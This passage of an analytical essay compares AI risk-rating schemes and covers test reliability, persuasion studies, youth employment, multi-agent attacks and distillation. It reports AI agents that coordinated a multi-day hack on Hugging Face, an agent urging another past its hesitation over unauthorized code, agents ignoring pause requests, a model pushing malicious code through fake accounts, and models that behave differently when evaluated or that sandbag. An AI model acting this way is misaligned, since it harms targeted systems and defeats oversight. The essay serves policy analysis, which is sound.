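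Defenders of capability levels can reply that ability limits how much harm a model can do, while good behavior may disappear if the model is jailbroken, trained further or stolen. The argument is strong for misuse, because the attacker supplies the intention. For models acting on their own, it is reassuring only while they are too weak to do much damage. Once every leading model can break into a company, they differ in risk mostly because some try to do it more often than others.

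### Tests that may mislead

Models that recognize a test may behave differently in real use, and models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out reasoning that a monitor could inspect. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence of safety than they used to be.

The doubt already affects how people interpret the July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they knew they were being evaluated.

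Compute thresholds avoid this problem, since the operations in a model's training can be counted without testing the model. Google's misalignment level makes some allowance for it, because a model reaches that level when Google can't rule out a danger, and so does OpenAI's research category for sandbagging. Percentile scales such as Levels of AGI use the scores without adjustment. Bad test results are still informative. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misbehavior as important evidence even when a model has remarked that its surroundings are simulated, partly because some models make the same remark in real use.

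### Persuasion and gradual social harm

Two experiments from 2026 seem to give conflicting results on how persuasive AI is. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026), a study from AISI and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) studied gradual persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

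The results are compatible. Both studies found that AI can be very persuasive when it tries to change someone's mind in a conversation about the subject. The covert chatbot could argue only when the topic came up, so its users may have seen few arguments. Together, the studies suggest that AI that persuades skillfully and openly is a more immediate concern than slow, hidden influence, at least over two months and on one policy.

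Small effects can still matter at scale. If a shift of 1 point meant that one user in 100 changed sides on a policy, a chatbot with 50 million users would change 500,000 minds. That could decide a close referendum on it, though people who change their opinion don't necessarily change their vote.

Of the three companies' voluntary frameworks, only Google's has a threshold for manipulation. Neither experiment suggests that a model has reached it, because the threshold requires systematic changes in high-stakes settings and harm on a severe scale. OpenAI has removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, and its legal framework covers manipulation but doesn't divide it into tiers.

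Work is another area where harm could build up gradually. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This gap doesn't measure how many jobs AI eliminated, and other causes may contribute to it. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that in Canada, hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

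None of the three companies' frameworks has a threshold for lost jobs. OpenAI's fifth stage and Morris and colleagues' autonomy levels both point to job losses, but they are descriptive, so a system could reach the relevant level without anyone having to prepare for the consequences.

OpenAI argued for dropping persuasion on the grounds that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, but this argument applies better to jobs than to persuasion. A developer can withhold a model that would help someone make a pathogen, but no single model is likely to be responsible for the employment gap, and withholding one probably wouldn't close it. Governments also decide on taxes, training and unemployment insurance. A developer has much more control over persuasion, since it decides whether its chatbot may argue covertly and can measure how well the chatbot does so before release.

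### Many agents and many developers

The agents that attacked Hugging Face achieved more together than a test of any one of them might have suggested. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they coordinated a hack over several days on their message board. OpenAI found that some agents searched for flaws while others looked for passwords or organized the work. They also influenced one another's judgment. One agent recognized that it shouldn't run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems and paused, but another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

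Agents that share their discoveries can be far more likely to succeed than agents that work separately. Suppose an attack has three steps, and each agent has a 1% chance of working out each step. An agent working alone has a one-in-a-million chance of completing all three (0.01³). If 300 agents work separately, the chance that at least one completes the attack is about 0.03%. If they share every discovery, the chance that at least one agent solves each step is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, and the chance that the group solves all three is 0.95³, or about 86%.

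Real groups do worse than this. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but copies of one model tend to get stuck in the same places. Some of OpenAI's agents also ignored requests to pause, and their traffic blocked other agents' work.

This makes it unclear what OpenAI should have rated. One way for a model to be rated Critical is to carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI concluded from the incident that agents working together can "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is close to that definition. But the definition refers to a model, and many agents running on more than one model carried out the attack. OpenAI's later tests of Astra did measure a team, since they allowed it to direct up to 64 subagents. However, a developer sets up such a team deliberately, whereas the agents in OpenAI's and AISI's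 incidents were on separate runs and found one another.

Feng and colleagues consider how agents at different levels would work together, but they would still certify each agent individually. Someone could certify 300 agents accurately and still learn little about what they might do as a group.

Risk can also spread between companies through distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026) reports that in September, three US security agencies accused companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba of doing this on an "industrial scale". The technique is common and not in itself illegal. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes a US official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar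 with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The best models that anyone can download are some months behind the leading closed ones, and OpenAI expects open models to match the abilities behind the Hugging Face attack soon. Suppose a company rates its model Critical and offers its most dangerous skills only to vetted defenders. If an open model has the same skills eight months later, the restriction has delayed public access to them by eight months. This delay helps if defenders use it to repair their software. But the rating doesn't indicate how long the protection will last, which depends on other developers. A distilled copy also lacks the original's account checks and monitoring, which stay on the first company's servers.

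Even if every developer meets its own standard, the total risk may be too high. Suppose ten developers each keep the chance of causing a catastrophe to 1% a year, and the risks are independent. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6% a year. A regulator that wanted the total below 1% would have to hold each developer to about 0.1%.

Anthropic recognizes this problem most directly, in its policy's recommendations for the whole industry. Its automated-research threshold can also depend on the pace of overall AI progress. OpenAI and Google consider their competitors mainly when deciding whether they may relax their own safeguards. The European and Californian laws apply the same threshold to many companies, but they assess each company separately and don't limit the total.

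The companies can reasonably reply that they control only their own models. A rule that held OpenAI responsible for what an unrelated developer releases would be hard to enforce and might leave nobody clearly accountable. Governments are better placed to set an industry-wide limit. Companies can still test groups of agents, including separate runs that aren't supposed to communicate, and watch for customers who seem to be collecting outputs to train a competing model.

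### Coverage and the case for a narrow scheme

| Scheme | Harm before release | Propensity | Misleading tests | Persuasion and jobs | Many agents or developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | No | No | No | Lists both as example risks | No |
| OpenAI's five stages | No | No | No | Top stage implies replacing workers | No |
| Feng and colleagues' user roles | If the developer seeks a certificate | Partly, through evidence that an agent stays within its level | Partly, through private outside tests | No | Discusses teams but rates single agents |
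| Anthropic's policy | Partly, through its misalignment threshold | In its risk reports | Partly, in its risk reports | No | Recommendations for the industry |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Security at High, full safeguards at Critical | As part of the case for safeguards | Studies sandbagging | No | Considers competitors' releases |
| Google's framework | Partly, through its misalignment level | When judging the remaining risk | Partly, when it can't rule out a danger | Manipulation only | Considers competitors' models |
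| EU and California tiers | Partly, through developers' own frameworks | Left to developers | Avoid the problem when deciding whom to cover | Manipulation, in OpenAI's legal framework | Cover many developers, one at a time |

Covering every risk marked "no" in this table would not necessarily make the schemes better. OpenAI sets a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude", and it handles lesser harms through other policies. Companies also have limited staff to run tests, and a company's promise to halt development is believable only if it expects to act on that promise rarely.

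More thresholds also mean more false alarms. Suppose each threshold has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model. If the thresholds are independent, 14% of harmless models would trigger at least one of three (1 − 0.95³), and 54% would trigger at least one of 15. A company that had to stop work on half its harmless models would soon look for ways to weaken its rules. Thresholds for persuasion or jobs might be especially unreliable, because researchers are still working out how large the effects are and what causes them.

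These are good reasons to keep the list of thresholds short, but they don't justify weak precautions below the thresholds. Isolating test environments and watching agents as they work cost money and slow research, but they protect against many kinds of accident and don't depend on predicting which one will happen. Precautions also have to increase as models become more capable. AISI accepted the risk of leaving internet access on when it tested earlier generations, and it admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough.
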